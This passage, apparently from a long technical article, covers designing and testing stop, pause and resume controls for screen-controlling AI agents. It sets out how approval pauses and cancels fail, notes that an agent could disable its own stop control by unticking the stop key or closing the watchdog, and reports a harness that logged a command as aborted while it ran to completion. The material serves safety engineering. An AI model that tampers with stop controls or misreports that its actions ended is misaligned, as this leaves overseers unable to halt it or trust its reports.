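| A parallel action runs during an approval pause | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No such pause | Yes |
| An action repeats on resume | Yes | No | No | No | – | Yes |
| An action on a worker thread takes effect after a cancel | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
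| An asynchronous action takes effect after a cancel | No | – | No | No | – | Yes |
| An action takes effect after a reported timeout | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |

A dash means that the test didn't apply or that Khan didn't run it. CrewAI requests human feedback only after a tool has run, so it has no approval pause to test. Its "No" for timeouts isn't very reassuring, because CrewAI keeps the caller waiting past the deadline until the action has taken effect. OpenAI's framework avoids the problem for ordinary blocking tools by not allowing timeouts on them.

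The first row violates B1. In these frameworks, an approval request pauses its own branch but not parallel branches. If one model reply calls for a refund and an email, and only the refund needs approval, the email can go out while the person is still reading the request. By then it is too late to reject the whole plan, which violates B2.

Khan also ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows in LangGraph to find the limits of this fault. All 577 actions that ran in the same step as the approval request took effect during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions in later steps did, nor did any of the 363 that came after the request on its own branch. A developer can therefore protect an action by placing it after the approval request, but this does not stop other actions in the same step as the request.

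The actions repeat because LangGraph restarts an interrupted step from the beginning. If the step sent an email just before requesting approval, it sends the email again after the person approves. The frameworks without this fault keep a record of completed work. A screen harness needs the same kind of record, or it may press Return in the chat window twice.

The worker-thread result is the most relevant to a cancel button. A worker thread lets a slow tool run without blocking the rest of the program. In all five Python frameworks, the tool's action took effect after the caller had received confirmation that the run had stopped. Khan got a similar result with Temporal, a system for running long workflows. A tool that regularly reported to Temporal detected the cancel and had no effect, but without these reports, the same tool's action took effect after the cancel.

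### How often it happens with real models

Khan then connected four models to LangGraph and gave each 300 runs on three tasks. In 215 of the 1,200 runs, an action took effect during the approval pause.

| Model | Runs with an effect during the pause |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 of 300 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 of 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 of 300 |
| DeepSeek chat model | 0 of 300 |

Whenever a model requested the risky action together with a harmless one, the risky action took effect during the pause. The test workflow put the approval request and the risky action on separate branches, so this was bound to happen given the results without a model, as Khan acknowledges. Models vary in how often they make such combined requests.

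Khan chose the three tasks because they tended to produce combined requests, so the 18 percent overall rate isn't an estimate for everyday use. On customer-service tasks from an independent benchmark, none of the 71 replies that contained a risky action also contained a harmless lookup. However, nine of GPT-4o's 52 replies with a risky action contained two or more. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, both released in 2024, account for 189 of the 215 cases, so newer models may behave quite differently.

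Khan found 13 public reports of related faults, including a LlamaIndex task that ran to completion after its user had cancelled it. None described an action taking effect while someone was still deciding. People may not notice when this happens, but the reports don't show that it is common. The evidence for what the frameworks allow is stronger than the evidence for how often it affects people.

### What carries over to screen control

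Khan tested agent frameworks, not screen control, and none of the tools in the tests held down a key or dragged a file. An agent that uses only the mouse and keyboard avoids the parallel-action fault if the harness runs actions in order and waits at each approval request. Clauses B3 and B4 still apply, because the harness can repeat a click after a resume or send one from a thread left running after a cancel.

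Pausing mouse and keyboard input does not stop work that the agent has started with shell or file tools. Suppose the agent starts a command that copies 4,000 files to a shared drive, then fills in a form while the command runs. When the person presses Escape, the pointer stops and the screen shows "Paused", but the copying continues because the command does not go through the input layer.

The harness should keep a list of running tools next to its input record, and every tool should check the stop flag before it starts. On a cancel, the harness can signal each running command to end, wait a few seconds, and then kill it and any processes it started. Killing a command halfway through a write can damage the file. Copilot CLI avoids this by letting a write in progress finish and abandoning any later changes.

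Pausing a running command is harder than cancelling it. Unix systems can suspend a process and continue it later, but a suspended process keeps its file locks and may lose its network connections. Threads halted with Java's old `suspend` method also kept their locks. It is usually better to let a short command finish. For a long one, the harness should show the command and let the person decide whether to end it.

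### A gate outside the framework

Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a small separate program that every effect has to pass before it happens. It works as follows:

1. Before a tool acts, a short piece of code around it sends the gate the run's identifier, a key for this particular effect and a note of whether it needs approval.
2. The gate refuses if someone has cancelled the run, if the effect has already gone through once or if the person has rejected it.
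3. If the effect needs approval, the gate holds it until the person decides.
4. Otherwise the gate releases it, and only then does the tool act.

The gate checks for a cancel before it processes an approval, so clicking Approve on an old request after cancelling the task does nothing. A forgotten thread may keep computing after a cancel, but the gate blocks the resulting action. With the gate in place, none of the 1,200 live runs had an effect during the pause. In 20 customer-service conversations, the gate also let through all 20 legitimate changes, with a typical delay of 1.1 milliseconds.

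This works only if every effect goes through the gate, a condition known as complete mediation. A tool that the developer forgot to connect can bypass it. Khan prevented this for network effects on Linux by blocking the tools' network access to everything except the gate. A forgotten tool then fails with an error instead of sending the email. Files and other local channels need separate restrictions.

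Blocking the network doesn't work for an agent that clicks in a browser, because the browser uses the same connection to load the page and to send the message when the agent clicks Send. For mouse and keyboard actions, the gate has to sit in the input layer, where it may receive only coordinates. It can still enforce a cancel, but it can hold the clicks that need approval only if something else identifies them.

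Two details also need changing for mouse and keyboard input. First, the gate should identify repeated actions by the model's request identifier and the action's position in the batch. This is better than using coordinates, because an agent may have good reason to click Next five times in the same place, and the gate would refuse the last four clicks as repeats. Second, key and mouse-button releases have to bypass the gate. SoundGate is designed to refuse every action when the gate is unreachable, which is right for a payment but would leave Ctrl held down.

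### Why cancel isn't undo

A cancel prevents later actions and leaves earlier ones in place. *The Law of Stop* describes effects outside the agent's own environment, which no interruption can undo, as a blind spot. SoundGate also can't undo an effect it has already released. The *Singapore Consensus* treats reversal as a separate duty of whoever controls the environment where the agent acts.

The word "cancel" can mislead people. In a settings dialog, Cancel usually discards the changes, so someone might expect canceling an agent's task to undo the 200 file renames it has already made. A label such as "End task, keep changes" avoids the confusion. The harness can then offer to restore files as a separate step.

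Restoring them automatically would be a mistake. It would make further changes just after the person asked the agent to stop, and it could overwrite work the person did during a takeover. Some people also cancel because the agent has already done enough.

Backups are the simplest way to restore changed files. Google's Gemini app for Mac makes a temporary copy of every file it works with, according to TechRadar's *Google Gemini can now take control of your Mac*. It deletes the copies after 24 hours, or when the user starts a new task and is happy with the outcome. If a user cancels on Friday and notices the damage on Monday, the copies will be gone. It is also safer to recover the files before giving the agent anything else to do, because the app might treat a request for repairs as a new task.

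Copilot CLI can return to the point before an earlier prompt and restore the files it has changed since. It skips files over 10 MB, files that no longer match what it last wrote, and any turn in which more than 500 files changed. GitHub's documentation is inconsistent about whether rewinding preserves the person's own edits. According to most of it, they are safe, but according to a warning box, rewinding reverts the whole workspace, including manual edits, and deletes new files. Until GitHub resolves this, copying anything important before rewinding is safer.

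Restoring a snapshot of a virtual machine covers more, because it restores programs and settings as well as files. It also removes everything the person did after the snapshot. If the agent sent the signed report after the snapshot, the restored chat program may have no local record of it, and an agent that repeats the task could send the report again. The harness should keep its log outside the virtual machine so that the record of sent messages survives.

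Restoring a backup or snapshot doesn't change the colleague's copy of the report. Deleting the message or writing to the colleague is a new action with its own consequences. The log should therefore list effects outside the computer separately, with the time and recipient, so the person knows what a restore won't undo.

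## Resuming on a screen that may have changed

When a person presses Resume, the harness still has a list of actions it hasn't run, but the model planned them for an earlier state of the screen. In the signed-report example, suppose the person pauses the agent mid-drag and the harness returns the file to its folder. If the harness then ran the rest of the old batch, it would drag the file to the chat window again, type the caption and press Return.

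| While the agent was paused, the person | Continuing the old batch | Planning again |
|---|---|---|
| did nothing | Works, and saves about three seconds | Works |
| moved the chat window | Drops the file on whatever is there now | The model can drag to the new position |
| opened a chat with someone else | Sends the report to the wrong person | The other name is on the new screenshot |
| sent the report | Sends it twice | The sent message is on the new screenshot |

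Planning again requires one more model reply, which takes three seconds in this example, and one more screenshot, which Anthropic estimates at roughly 1,000 to 1,800 input tokens. That is minor compared with sending a report to the wrong person. The user may also have pressed stop because the plan was wrong, in which case continuing the batch would do what they were trying to prevent.

### The resume procedure

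1. Wait for the person to press Resume.
2. Check that neither the agent nor the person is holding a key or mouse button.
3. Wait for the screen to settle, then take a new screenshot.
4. Discard the actions left over from the old batch.
5. Send the model the results of the old batch, the pause report and the new screenshot.
6. Let the model plan again, and only then allow new input.

The harness shouldn't resume just because the mouse is still, since the person may be reading or on the phone. If they are holding Ctrl when they click Resume, the harness has to wait until they let go.

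When the agent resumes, any keys and mouse buttons it was holding before the pause stay released. If the model was dragging a file with `left_mouse_down`, the pause report has to record that the drag is over. Otherwise the model may send `left_mouse_up` and continue as if the file had moved.

Half a second is often too short a wait in step 3. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports that in desktop tests the screen took a median of 1.22 seconds to settle after an action, and about 16 seconds or longer in the slowest one percent of cases. A page may still be loading after the person's last click before Resume. The harness can wait until the screen stops changing, up to a limit of perhaps ten seconds, and tell the model if the wait reached that limit.

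When the agent resumes, it is better to keep the screenshots from before the pause and label the new one clearly. Deleting the old screenshots would prevent the model from using their coordinates, but on Anthropic's newest models it would also invalidate the model's later reasoning in the conversation history.

If the person pressed stop while the model was generating, there is no batch to answer, so the harness sends a fresh request with the new screenshot and the pause report. Su and colleagues do much the same when a screen change interrupts their agent, and they leave the unfinished reply out of its history.

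### What the model is told about the old batch

Anthropic's interface requires the next message to include a result for every action in a batch, and it rejects the request if any are missing. A developer can easily overlook this because the pause works and the error appears only on resume. If the list of results is empty, Anthropic's sample loop instead treats the task as complete and exits.

Anthropic tells developers that when an action fails, they should answer each later action in the batch with a set text: "Not executed: an earlier computer action in this turn failed." This text is misleading after a human stop. A model that is told the drag failed may look for another way to attach the report, such as the chat program's menu, when the person didn't want it attached. The text also omits that someone may have used the computer in the meantime.

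Anthropic prescribes that sentence for failures, not for a stop by a person, so the harness can use its own. Claude may respond more reliably to the standard sentence, and developers should test any replacement with the model they use. Four texts cover the possible outcomes:

| Outcome | When it applies | Error? | Text for the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Done | The harness sent every event and confirmed the effect | No | "Done before the user paused the task. The screen may have changed since." |
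| Partly done | The harness sent some events and knows how the action ended | Yes | "Partly done: the user paused the task during this action." Then what happened, and "Check the new screenshot before repeating it." |
| Not started | The harness sent no events | Yes | "Not started: the user paused the task before this action. Plan again from the new screenshot." |
| Outcome unknown | The harness sent events but couldn't confirm the effect | Yes | "Outcome unknown: this action may have taken effect. If the screen does not show whether it did, ask the user before repeating it." |

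The harness must report an action as "not started" only if it has sent none of that action's input. If it has typed three letters of the caption and reports the action as not started, the model will probably type the whole caption after them. For text, the "partly done" message should give the exact characters sent.

The "outcome unknown" status matters most just after a commit point, such as pressing Return in the chat window. Marking that action as done could leave the report unsent, and marking it as not started could cause the agent to send it twice, similar to the repeated actions Khan found in LangGraph.

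The reply below is to the signed-report batch, which was stopped at the second of its four actions. The identifiers are shortened, and three dots replace the image data.

```
[
  {
    "type": "tool_result",
    "tool_use_id": "toolu_click",
    "toolset_name": "computer",
    "content": "Done before the user paused the task.
                The screen may have changed since."
  },
  {
    "type": "tool_result",
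    "tool_use_id": "toolu_drag",
    "toolset_name": "computer",
    "is_error": true,
    "content": "Partly done: the user paused the task during
                this action. The harness cancelled the drag, and
                the file was still in its folder at that point.
                Check the new screenshot before repeating it."
  },
  {
    "type": "tool_result",
    "tool_use_id": "toolu_type",
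    "toolset_name": "computer",
    "is_error": true,
    "content": "Not started: the user paused the task before
                this action. Plan again from the new screenshot."
  },
  {
    "type": "tool_result",
    "tool_use_id": "toolu_screenshot",
    "toolset_name": "computer",
    "content": [
      {
        "type": "text",
        "text": "New screenshot, taken after the user resumed.
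                 The user used the mouse and keyboard during the
                 pause. The chat window has moved. User's note:
                 'Send it to Priya, not Tom.' No keys or mouse
                 buttons are held."
      },
      {
        "type": "image",
        "source": {
          "type": "base64",
          "media_type": "image/png",
          "data": "..."
        }
      }
    ]
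  }
]
```

The line breaks inside the texts are only for readability, and real JSON needs each text on one line. The drag's result should also contain the full drag report.

The fourth action asked for a screenshot, so the harness can return the new one as a normal result and add a summary of the pause. If a batch ends with some other action, Anthropic lets the harness attach a screenshot to the last result. But Anthropic's examples of error results contain only text, so developers should check that the interface accepts an image in an error result.

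### Takeover and handing control back

During a takeover, the agent should observe nothing by default. The harness should take no screenshots. Its keyboard hook still has to track which keys are down, but it shouldn't store what the person types. People often take over to enter something the agent shouldn't have. Cloudflare's *Human in the Loop*, the documentation for a service that runs browsers remotely, lists passwords and multi-factor logins among the uses for a takeover.

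If the person's takeover isn't recorded, the model receives only the screen as it looks afterwards. Recording the takeover gives the model a fuller account and is reasonable on a test machine with no private data. On someone's own desktop, recording should be off unless that person turns it on.

The first screenshot after the takeover can still reveal a password or a bank balance. A line beside the Resume button, such as "Resuming sends a picture of this screen to the model", gives the person a chance to close the window first. After a login, showing the person the screenshot before sending it is worth the extra click.

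An agent needs a clear signal that the person has handed back control. In the simpler of the two methods that Cloudflare documents, the script treats a page change as a sign that the person has finished. In Cloudflare's example, the script waits until GitHub's page contains a username, which happens as soon as the login succeeds. The script may then move to another page while the person is still reading a security notice.

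In July 2026 Cloudflare added what *Browser Run adds structured handoff for Human in the Loop* calls "a formal pause-and-resume flow". It works as follows:

1. The script starts listening for a `handoffComplete` event.
2. It creates a link to the live browser and sends it to the person.
3. It calls `Cloudflare.handoff` with instructions, such as "Please log in", and waits.
4. The person opens the link, does the work and selects "Done" or "Failed".
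5. The event tells the script whether the handoff succeeded and, if it didn't, the reason.

The script starts listening before it requests the handoff so that it can't miss a quick answer. This flow starts when the script requests help rather than when a person uses a stop control, but both can end the same way.

Clicking "Done" lets the script continue, but it doesn't prove that the login worked. In Cloudflare's example of a structured handoff, the script goes straight to the profile settings after "Done". In the example with the simpler method, the script reads the username from the page first. A harness should wait for the button and then check the page.

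The event also fires if the handoff times out. Developers can set a limit of up to 30 minutes, or set no limit. The sample script closes the browser after a timeout, which would be a poor choice for a stop control because the person may be halfway through a form. The harness should keep the task paused and remind the person.

Time limits can also conflict. In the same sample, the handoff lasts ten minutes but the link expires after five by default, so someone who reads the message after six minutes apparently can't open the browser, even though the script is still waiting. Browserless' *Hybrid Automation*, which describes a similar service, notes that the link's time limit doesn't keep the browser alive. Before resuming, the harness should check that the browser session still exists.

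### Describing what the person changed

The harness can compare the workspace before and after the pause without recording anything in between. It can read the open windows, their positions and which one is in front from the accessibility interface. If the person has allowed it, the harness can also list changed files in the folders the task uses. It should report the changes without attributing them to the person, since a download or another program may have caused some of them.

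Only the person can explain why they changed something. An optional text field beside the Resume button is enough for a note such as "I've attached the report, just add the caption". The harness should pass the note to the agent word for word and keep it separate from text on the screen, because a web page could display a fake note.

Designers should also tell the agent not to undo the person's changes. If someone moves a file out of the Archive folder during a takeover, an agent whose task is to fill that folder may put it back. When a change seems to conflict with the task, the agent should ask the person.

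### How well models adapt

A person who resumes a task may also change the request. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, tested this in April with six models on 165 web tasks, on sites such as a shop, a forum and a map. They rewrote each request so that it was incomplete, wrong or too restrictive at first. They then sent the correction after the agent had taken 60 percent as many actions as it took in an earlier run without the correction.

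When the correction added missing details, Claude Opus 4.5 completed about 55 percent of the tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 about 38 percent and Mistral Large 3 about 23 percent. Most successes came within ten actions of the correction. When the first request contained a mistake, most models completed almost none of the tasks without the correction, so they were clearly using it.

It is harder to tell how much the interruption hurt performance, because Zou and colleagues compare these runs with runs that never received the correction, not with runs that had the full request from the start. Some runs may have failed only because the task was hard.

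They also varied when the correction came. Opus 4.5 did better with late corrections, completing 47 percent of tasks when the correction came a fifth of the way through and 57 percent when it came four fifths of the way through. They conclude that smaller models do worse with late corrections, but their table gives Haiku and DeepSeek V3.1 identical results at three of the four positions, even for individual websites, which looks like a copying error.

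In one of their examples, an agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user added that the trip should start at Randyland, a place in Pittsburgh. In the failed run, the agent received the message but left the old starting point in the "From" field, so its answer described the wrong route. The agent in the successful run changed the field and calculated the route again. When the request changes during a pause, the harness should tell the model to check anything it has already filled in.

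This benchmark tests whether a model can combine a new request with its own earlier work. Nobody pauses the agent or touches the browser, so the benchmark doesn't test how the model handles a takeover, which adds changes the model didn't make.

Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) come closer to that in *Lost in Recovery*, their October study of five computer-use agents. They recorded successful runs on Linux and Windows desktops and kept only those that succeeded again in three replays. They then returned to a point partway through a run and had a model take a wrong step, such as opening the wrong window. The agent had to get back to the earlier state. A recovery counted as a success only if the screen matched the earlier one and replaying the rest of the original run completed the task.

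Some agents received only their usual instructions, and others were also told to return to the earlier state. The explicit instruction raised the success rate by about 18 percentage points on average. Without it, EvoCUA-32B, a model trained specifically for computer use, succeeded less than one percent of the time. This supports telling the model that something has changed, although the test is stricter than resuming requires, because an agent that left the wrong window open and still finished the task would count as a failure.

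The benefit for whole tasks was smaller and less consistent. Adding a recovery step raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 70.3 to 71.8 percent and lowered EvoCUA-32B's from 54.9 to 51.6 percent, with only two runs of each. After a person takes over, the agent usually shouldn't try to restore the old screen, because the person may have changed it on purpose.

The mistakes that Bang and colleagues describe may be more relevant than the averages. One agent was changing a font when the recovery left a terminal window covering the font menu. It scrolled down to look for Times New Roman as if the menu were still open. Another agent clicked an alignment button because the pointer was already on it, without first selecting the text. A takeover can easily leave a different window in front or the pointer on an unrelated button, so the pause report should name the window now in front and tell the agent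 to infer nothing from the pointer's position.

The study doesn't test changes made by a person, which may be larger or deliberate. It also excludes runs in which the agent returned several actions at once, so it provides no evidence about batches interrupted partway through.

### Checking the target before a click

Even after a fresh start, the screen can change while the model is generating its next reply. Su and colleagues built NightWatch, a small model that monitors the screen and checks each click just before the harness sends it. If the target has gone, changed or been covered by a dialog, the harness discards the click and runs the main model again. The check takes about a quarter of a second.

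The test covered 49 web tasks with moving content, such as games and live dashboards, with each task run three times. With the full system, the area around the target had changed before 3.6 percent of targeted actions. Without the check, that figure rose to 15.9 percent and the success rate fell from 44.2 to 36.1 percent, though the full system's results varied by about five points between runs.

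The check discarded only about three actions across 100 ordinary desktop tasks. Targets on a desktop rarely move by themselves. A person who takes over the mouse for several minutes can move them all, but NightWatch's tests only cover changes that happen within seconds.

Even with such a check, a harness can't safely continue the old batch, because a target can stay the same after the action has become wrong. If the person sent the report during the pause and left a new draft open, the Send button would look the same as before, and the check would let the click through. Comparing screenshots has a similar weakness, because the clipboard or a file may have changed without any visible sign.

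Comparing pixels is also too sensitive. Su and colleagues rebuilt an earlier method that rejects a click when the pixels on the screen change too much. With this check, the agent completed 33.3 percent of the web tasks, compared with 39.5 percent without a check, because the method also rejected clicks after harmless updates.

A target check therefore works best after the model has planned again, and it needs its own message. NightWatch returns "not executed: the screen changed before your action could run" and prompts the model for a new decision. In the web tests, the surrounding program adds "Try a different action", which is reasonable when a button has moved but wrong after a human stop.

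NightWatch discards at most two actions per step, so a page that keeps changing can't block the agent forever. For a click that could cross a commit point, the harness should pause after the second discard and ask the person, instead of letting the third attempt through.

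## Testing the control against what standards and laws require

Rules for stopping factory machines have existed for decades. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for machines' electrical equipment, defines three stop categories. The table lists each with its nearest equivalent for a screen agent.

| Category | On a machine | For a screen agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut power to the moving parts at once | Kill the harness |
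| 1 | Bring the parts to rest under control, then cut their power | Run the stop procedure, then shut off the input layer |
| 2 | Bring the parts to rest under control and leave their power on | Run the stop procedure and leave the input layer ready |

A pause that keeps the conversation but makes the input layer refuse every new press is closer to category 1 than to category 2, although at first glance cancel is category 1 and pause is category 2. The categories describe how movement ends and whether the moving parts keep power. They don't specify whether the job may continue afterwards, and the machine's controller can stay on when the moving parts lose power.

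ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, allows only stop categories 0 and 1. It doesn't cover software agents, but its reason for excluding category 2 also applies to them. If a paused harness leaves its input layer open, a forgotten worker thread can still click.

A category 0 stop works much worse on a computer than on most machines. Cutting a motor's power removes the force, but killing the harness while it is holding Ctrl leaves the key down. Machines that hold up a load have a similar problem, because the load can fall when the power is cut. Designers fit them with a brake that a spring closes when the power fails. For a harness, the watchdog does the same job by releasing any held keys when the harness dies.

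ISO 13850 also requires that resetting an emergency stop not restart the machine. The reset only makes a separate start command possible. For an agent, the equivalents of a reset include unlocking the laptop, reconnecting to a virtual machine, restarting the harness and dismissing the "Stopped" message, and none of these should start the agent again.

A Resume button resets the stop and restarts the agent in one click. That is fine when the person clicking it is the one who pressed stop. If two people are watching the same remote desktop, one may click Resume while the other is still clearing up, so the person who stopped the agent should have to release it before anyone can resume it.

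### What "a safe state" means for a drag

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system can interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". The system's provider has to build this in, and the organisation using the system has to assign people to oversee it.

Whether an agent is high-risk depends mainly on its purpose. An agent that screens job applicants is probably high-risk, but one that tidies a Downloads folder isn't. A company that adapts a general-purpose agent to screen applicants can become responsible for the provider's duties.

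These duties were due to start in August 2026. An amendment that took effect on 27 July moved them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The National Law Review reported the new dates in July.

The Act doesn't define a safe state for a half-finished drag. When the person pressed stop, the agent was dragging a scan over the client's synced folder. Freezing with the mouse button down or releasing it there would have counted as a halt, but neither was safe. Returning the file to Downloads was safe, but it meant sending more input after the stop. The Act's wording seems to allow a short, controlled finish, though there are no rulings on this yet.

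*The Law of Stop* lists the meaning of "safe state" among the questions lawmakers rarely answer. Its survey of 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam found binding stop requirements in only seven. None fully specifies what a stop must preserve or when operation may resume. A pause report and a resume procedure address these matters.

Developers therefore need their own definition. A workable one for a screen agent is that the agent is not holding down any key or mouse button, no drag is in progress, every program it started has ended or appears in the pause report, and the stop procedure itself has not crossed a commit point.

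*The Law of Stop* also examines 1,213 incidents of AI harm and finds no stop in about 80 percent of them. Where a stop was possible but absent, incidents involving agentic systems mostly lacked the technical means to stop the system, while those involving economic or informational harm mostly lacked someone with the authority to do so. Two language models coded the incidents, so the exact shares are somewhat uncertain.

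The consensus report from the 2026 safety meeting in Singapore adds that an agent must not be able to tamper with the controls that stop it. It recommends putting them outside the agent's reasoning loop, with system-level privileges. An agent with a mouse and keyboard could tamper with them without hacking, by unticking the stop key in the harness's settings or closing the watchdog's window while tidying the desktop. On Windows, it helps to run the watchdog and its settings as administrator and the harness with ordinary privileges, because Windows then blocks the agent's input to the watchdog and its settings.

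The AI Kill Switch Act, a US bill that would require the largest developers to be able to slow or shut down their models, was still in a House committee on 26 November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Among other things, developers would have to be able to stop a model from processing new requests, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. If a provider did this while an agent was holding down Ctrl, the harness would still have to release the key.

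### Six properties to check

The requirements are too general to test directly. For a screen agent, they come down to six properties:

1. After the screen shows "Stopped", the agent sends no more input.
2. No key or mouse button that the agent pressed is still down.
3. The agent's last input event falls within the latency bound for the action it was carrying out.
4. The pause report matches what happened.
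5. Only a person's request restarts the agent.
6. The agent can't disable the stop control.

A harness can have some of these properties and still be unsafe. For example, one that freezes with Ctrl held down lacks the second property, and one that releases every key and then clicks Send lacks the first. A harness could also achieve the first by waiting ten seconds before it shows "Stopped", so the latency bound needs its own check.

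The first property is similar to Khan's clause that no effect may follow a confirmed stop, but the property covers every keystroke, including harmless ones. The same fault can cause an unexpected letter or an unexpected payment, and the letter is easier to detect in a test.

### A stop that reported success too early

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, published in November 2026, covers stopping in card S2. The card sets out the design choices, the requirements, the ways they fail and a test. It applies to harnesses in general, most of which run commands and edit files without using the mouse.

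One suggestion on the card is to tell the model when nobody refused an action, or when another agent stopped it. When a stop closes an approval request, some harnesses report the request as "denied, do not retry". After a resume, the model would then avoid an action that nobody had rejected.

The test uses a scripted provider, a program that stands in for the model and returns prepared replies. The tester stops the harness at six moments: before a request goes out, in the middle of a reply, while an approval request is open, during a slow custom script, while a tool is running, and during the wait before a retry. The tester then checks that:

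- no new tool or model request has started
- no process started by a tool is still running
- each result gives the model the right explanation
- the harness has run its closing scripts and exited with the right code.

Resham Joshi, who wrote the paper, applied its checklist to Crewroom, Joshi's own desktop harness. The test sent Ctrl+C four seconds into a 30-second command. Crewroom immediately reported that the command was "aborted before completion", but the command ran to the end and had its effect. Crewroom exited only after the command finished, with code 0, which by convention means success. This happened in all three trials.

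When the test killed Crewroom outright instead, the command ended too, also in three out of three trials. In this mode, the orderly stop was therefore less effective than a crash, although it did prevent any further model requests. Anyone who read only a log entry of "aborted" would have thought the stop had worked. The test revealed the fault because it also checked for the command's effect.

These results are one builder's self-assessment. Joshi wrote the checklist, set the scoring rule and had no second rater, and neither Crewroom nor the test programs are public. Of the 30 items, 11 held, 14 didn't and five went untested. The stop failure is more convincing than the passes, because a builder has little reason to invent a fault. It shows that the fault can happen, but not how common it is in other harnesses.

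### Setting up the tests

A scripted provider also suits a screen agent, because a real model might output different actions each time. The agent should work in a virtual machine that the test restores before every run, with a dummy chat server in place of the real one.

The evidence has to come from outside the harness. A test window can record every key and mouse event it receives, the operating system can report which keys are down, and the chat server can show whether a message arrived. The test then compares these records with the pause report.

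Every event needs a sequence number. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* warns against using timestamps to decide whether something happened after a stop, because two events can share the same millisecond. A simulated clock can shorten long waits, but latency must be measured with a real one. Joshi lists reasons why tests passed while the installed program was wrong, including a simulated clock that hid a real delay.

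To stop the agent at an exact point, the test should set the stop flag from inside the input layer, because a key press takes time to detect (20 milliseconds in the earlier examples) and the agent may send another event before then. A smaller group of runs should use the real stop key to measure the full latency. If the harness ignores every Escape that comes from software, a person or a small USB device that acts as a keyboard must send the key press.

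### Where to stop the agent

The signed-report batch is a good first test because it contains a click, a drag, some typing and a commit point. Suppose the harness moves the pointer once before each press and ten times during the drag. The number of events is then:

click 3 + drag 13 + typing 56 = 72

The typing consists of 26 characters and Return, each with a press and a release, plus a press and release of Shift for the capital letter. There are 73 places to stop, including the moments before the first event and after the last.

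The developer should write down the expected result for each stopping point before running anything. If the stop comes during the drag (events 4 to 16), the file must end up back in its folder. After event 70, the caption is complete but Return hasn't been pressed, so the chat server must receive nothing. After event 71, Return is down and the report has been sent, so the pause report must list the typing as done or as having an unknown outcome, never as not started.

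The other tests cover times when no input is moving, or when something other than the mouse and keyboard is at work.

| When the stop arrives | How to set it up | The control passes if |
|---|---|---|
| During generation | Hold back the model's reply, stop, then let the reply arrive | None of its actions run |
| During generation, with the mouse button down | Send `left_mouse_down` in the previous reply | The button is up and the report says the drag is over |
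| During a long hold | Hold Delete for 300 seconds in a test document | Delete comes up within 54 milliseconds |
| During an approval request | Stop, then click Approve on the old request | Nothing happens |
| During a retry wait | Make the scripted provider fail, then stop before the next attempt | The harness sends no further request |
| During a shell command | Start one that creates a file after 30 seconds, then cancel | The file never appears |

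The approval test catches another fault on Joshi's card, in which a late click on Allow still runs the action. For the shell command, the test has to wait the full 30 seconds before checking for the file, because a check after five seconds would have missed the fault in Crewroom.

The test for the fifth property should cover everything that counts as a reset. It pauses the agent, locks and unlocks the screen, drops and restores the network connection, restarts the harness, and then waits several minutes for any event. For the sixth, the scripted provider sends the harness commands to click through the stop control's settings and close the watchdog. The stop key must still work afterwards.

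### Killing the harness mid-press

The watchdog needs a test of its own, which should kill the harness at three points:

1. After it has recorded Ctrl but before it has pressed the key.
2. While Ctrl is down.
3. After it has released Ctrl but before it has removed the entry.

The Ctrl key must be up in every case, and the harness must restart paused. In the first and third cases, the watchdog releases a key that the agent isn't holding, so the test should include a run in which the person is holding that key.

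Another run should suspend the harness instead of killing it, wait for the watchdog's two-second timeout and then try to wake the harness. If the harness wakes and presses Ctrl again, the watchdog released the key without killing the harness first.

The browser side should have a similar test, because WebDriver's shared release test covers keys but not mouse buttons. Killing the browser driver mid-drag shows whether the harness can still clean up without its usual release command.

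### How many repeats are enough

Some faults depend on which of two threads gets there first, so a test may pass many times before it fails. Joshi's card calls for 30 repeats of the approval and slow-script cases. If a fault appears in one run out of ten, the chance of missing it in 30 runs is:

0.9³⁰ ≈ 4 percent

For a fault that appears in one run out of 100, it is:

0.99³⁰ ≈ 74 percent

Lowering that second figure to about 5 percent takes 300 runs. Repeating each of the 73 stops in the signed-report batch 30 times takes 2,190 runs. At ten seconds each, including restoring the virtual machine, these take about six hours, so they can run overnight. The developer can save the 300 repeats for the riskiest moments, such as the one just before Return.

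Forcing the order of events is more efficient than waiting for a bad order to occur by chance. Some of Joshi's tests hold a reply until a named gate opens, so their timing never depends on a guessed delay. A stop test can use such a gate to hold one thread between checking the stop flag and sending a press. The stop procedure must then wait for that press and release the key or button. If it finishes before the press and shows "Stopped", the lock around the input record isn't working.

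The tests can also be faulty, so the developer should check them by breaking the control on purpose, for example by showing "Stopped" before the releases, leaving out the check before Return, or releasing the mouse button before pressing Escape in a drag. If every test still passes after such a change, a test is missing. Joshi made three such changes in Crewroom, which caused 35, 8 and 16 of about 40 recorded situations to fail.

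### Whether people use it

A control can pass all of these tests and still fail because nobody presses it. *The Law of Stop* describes a man who died ten days after he was caught in an escalator at a station near Boston in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them.

Article 14 requires that people be able to interrupt the system, so the developer should also try the control with people who haven't read the manual. Each person could watch the agent select the wrong file while preparing a message. The developer records who stops the agent, how long they take and what they try first. If most people move the mouse and only a few press Escape, mouse movement should pause the agent too.
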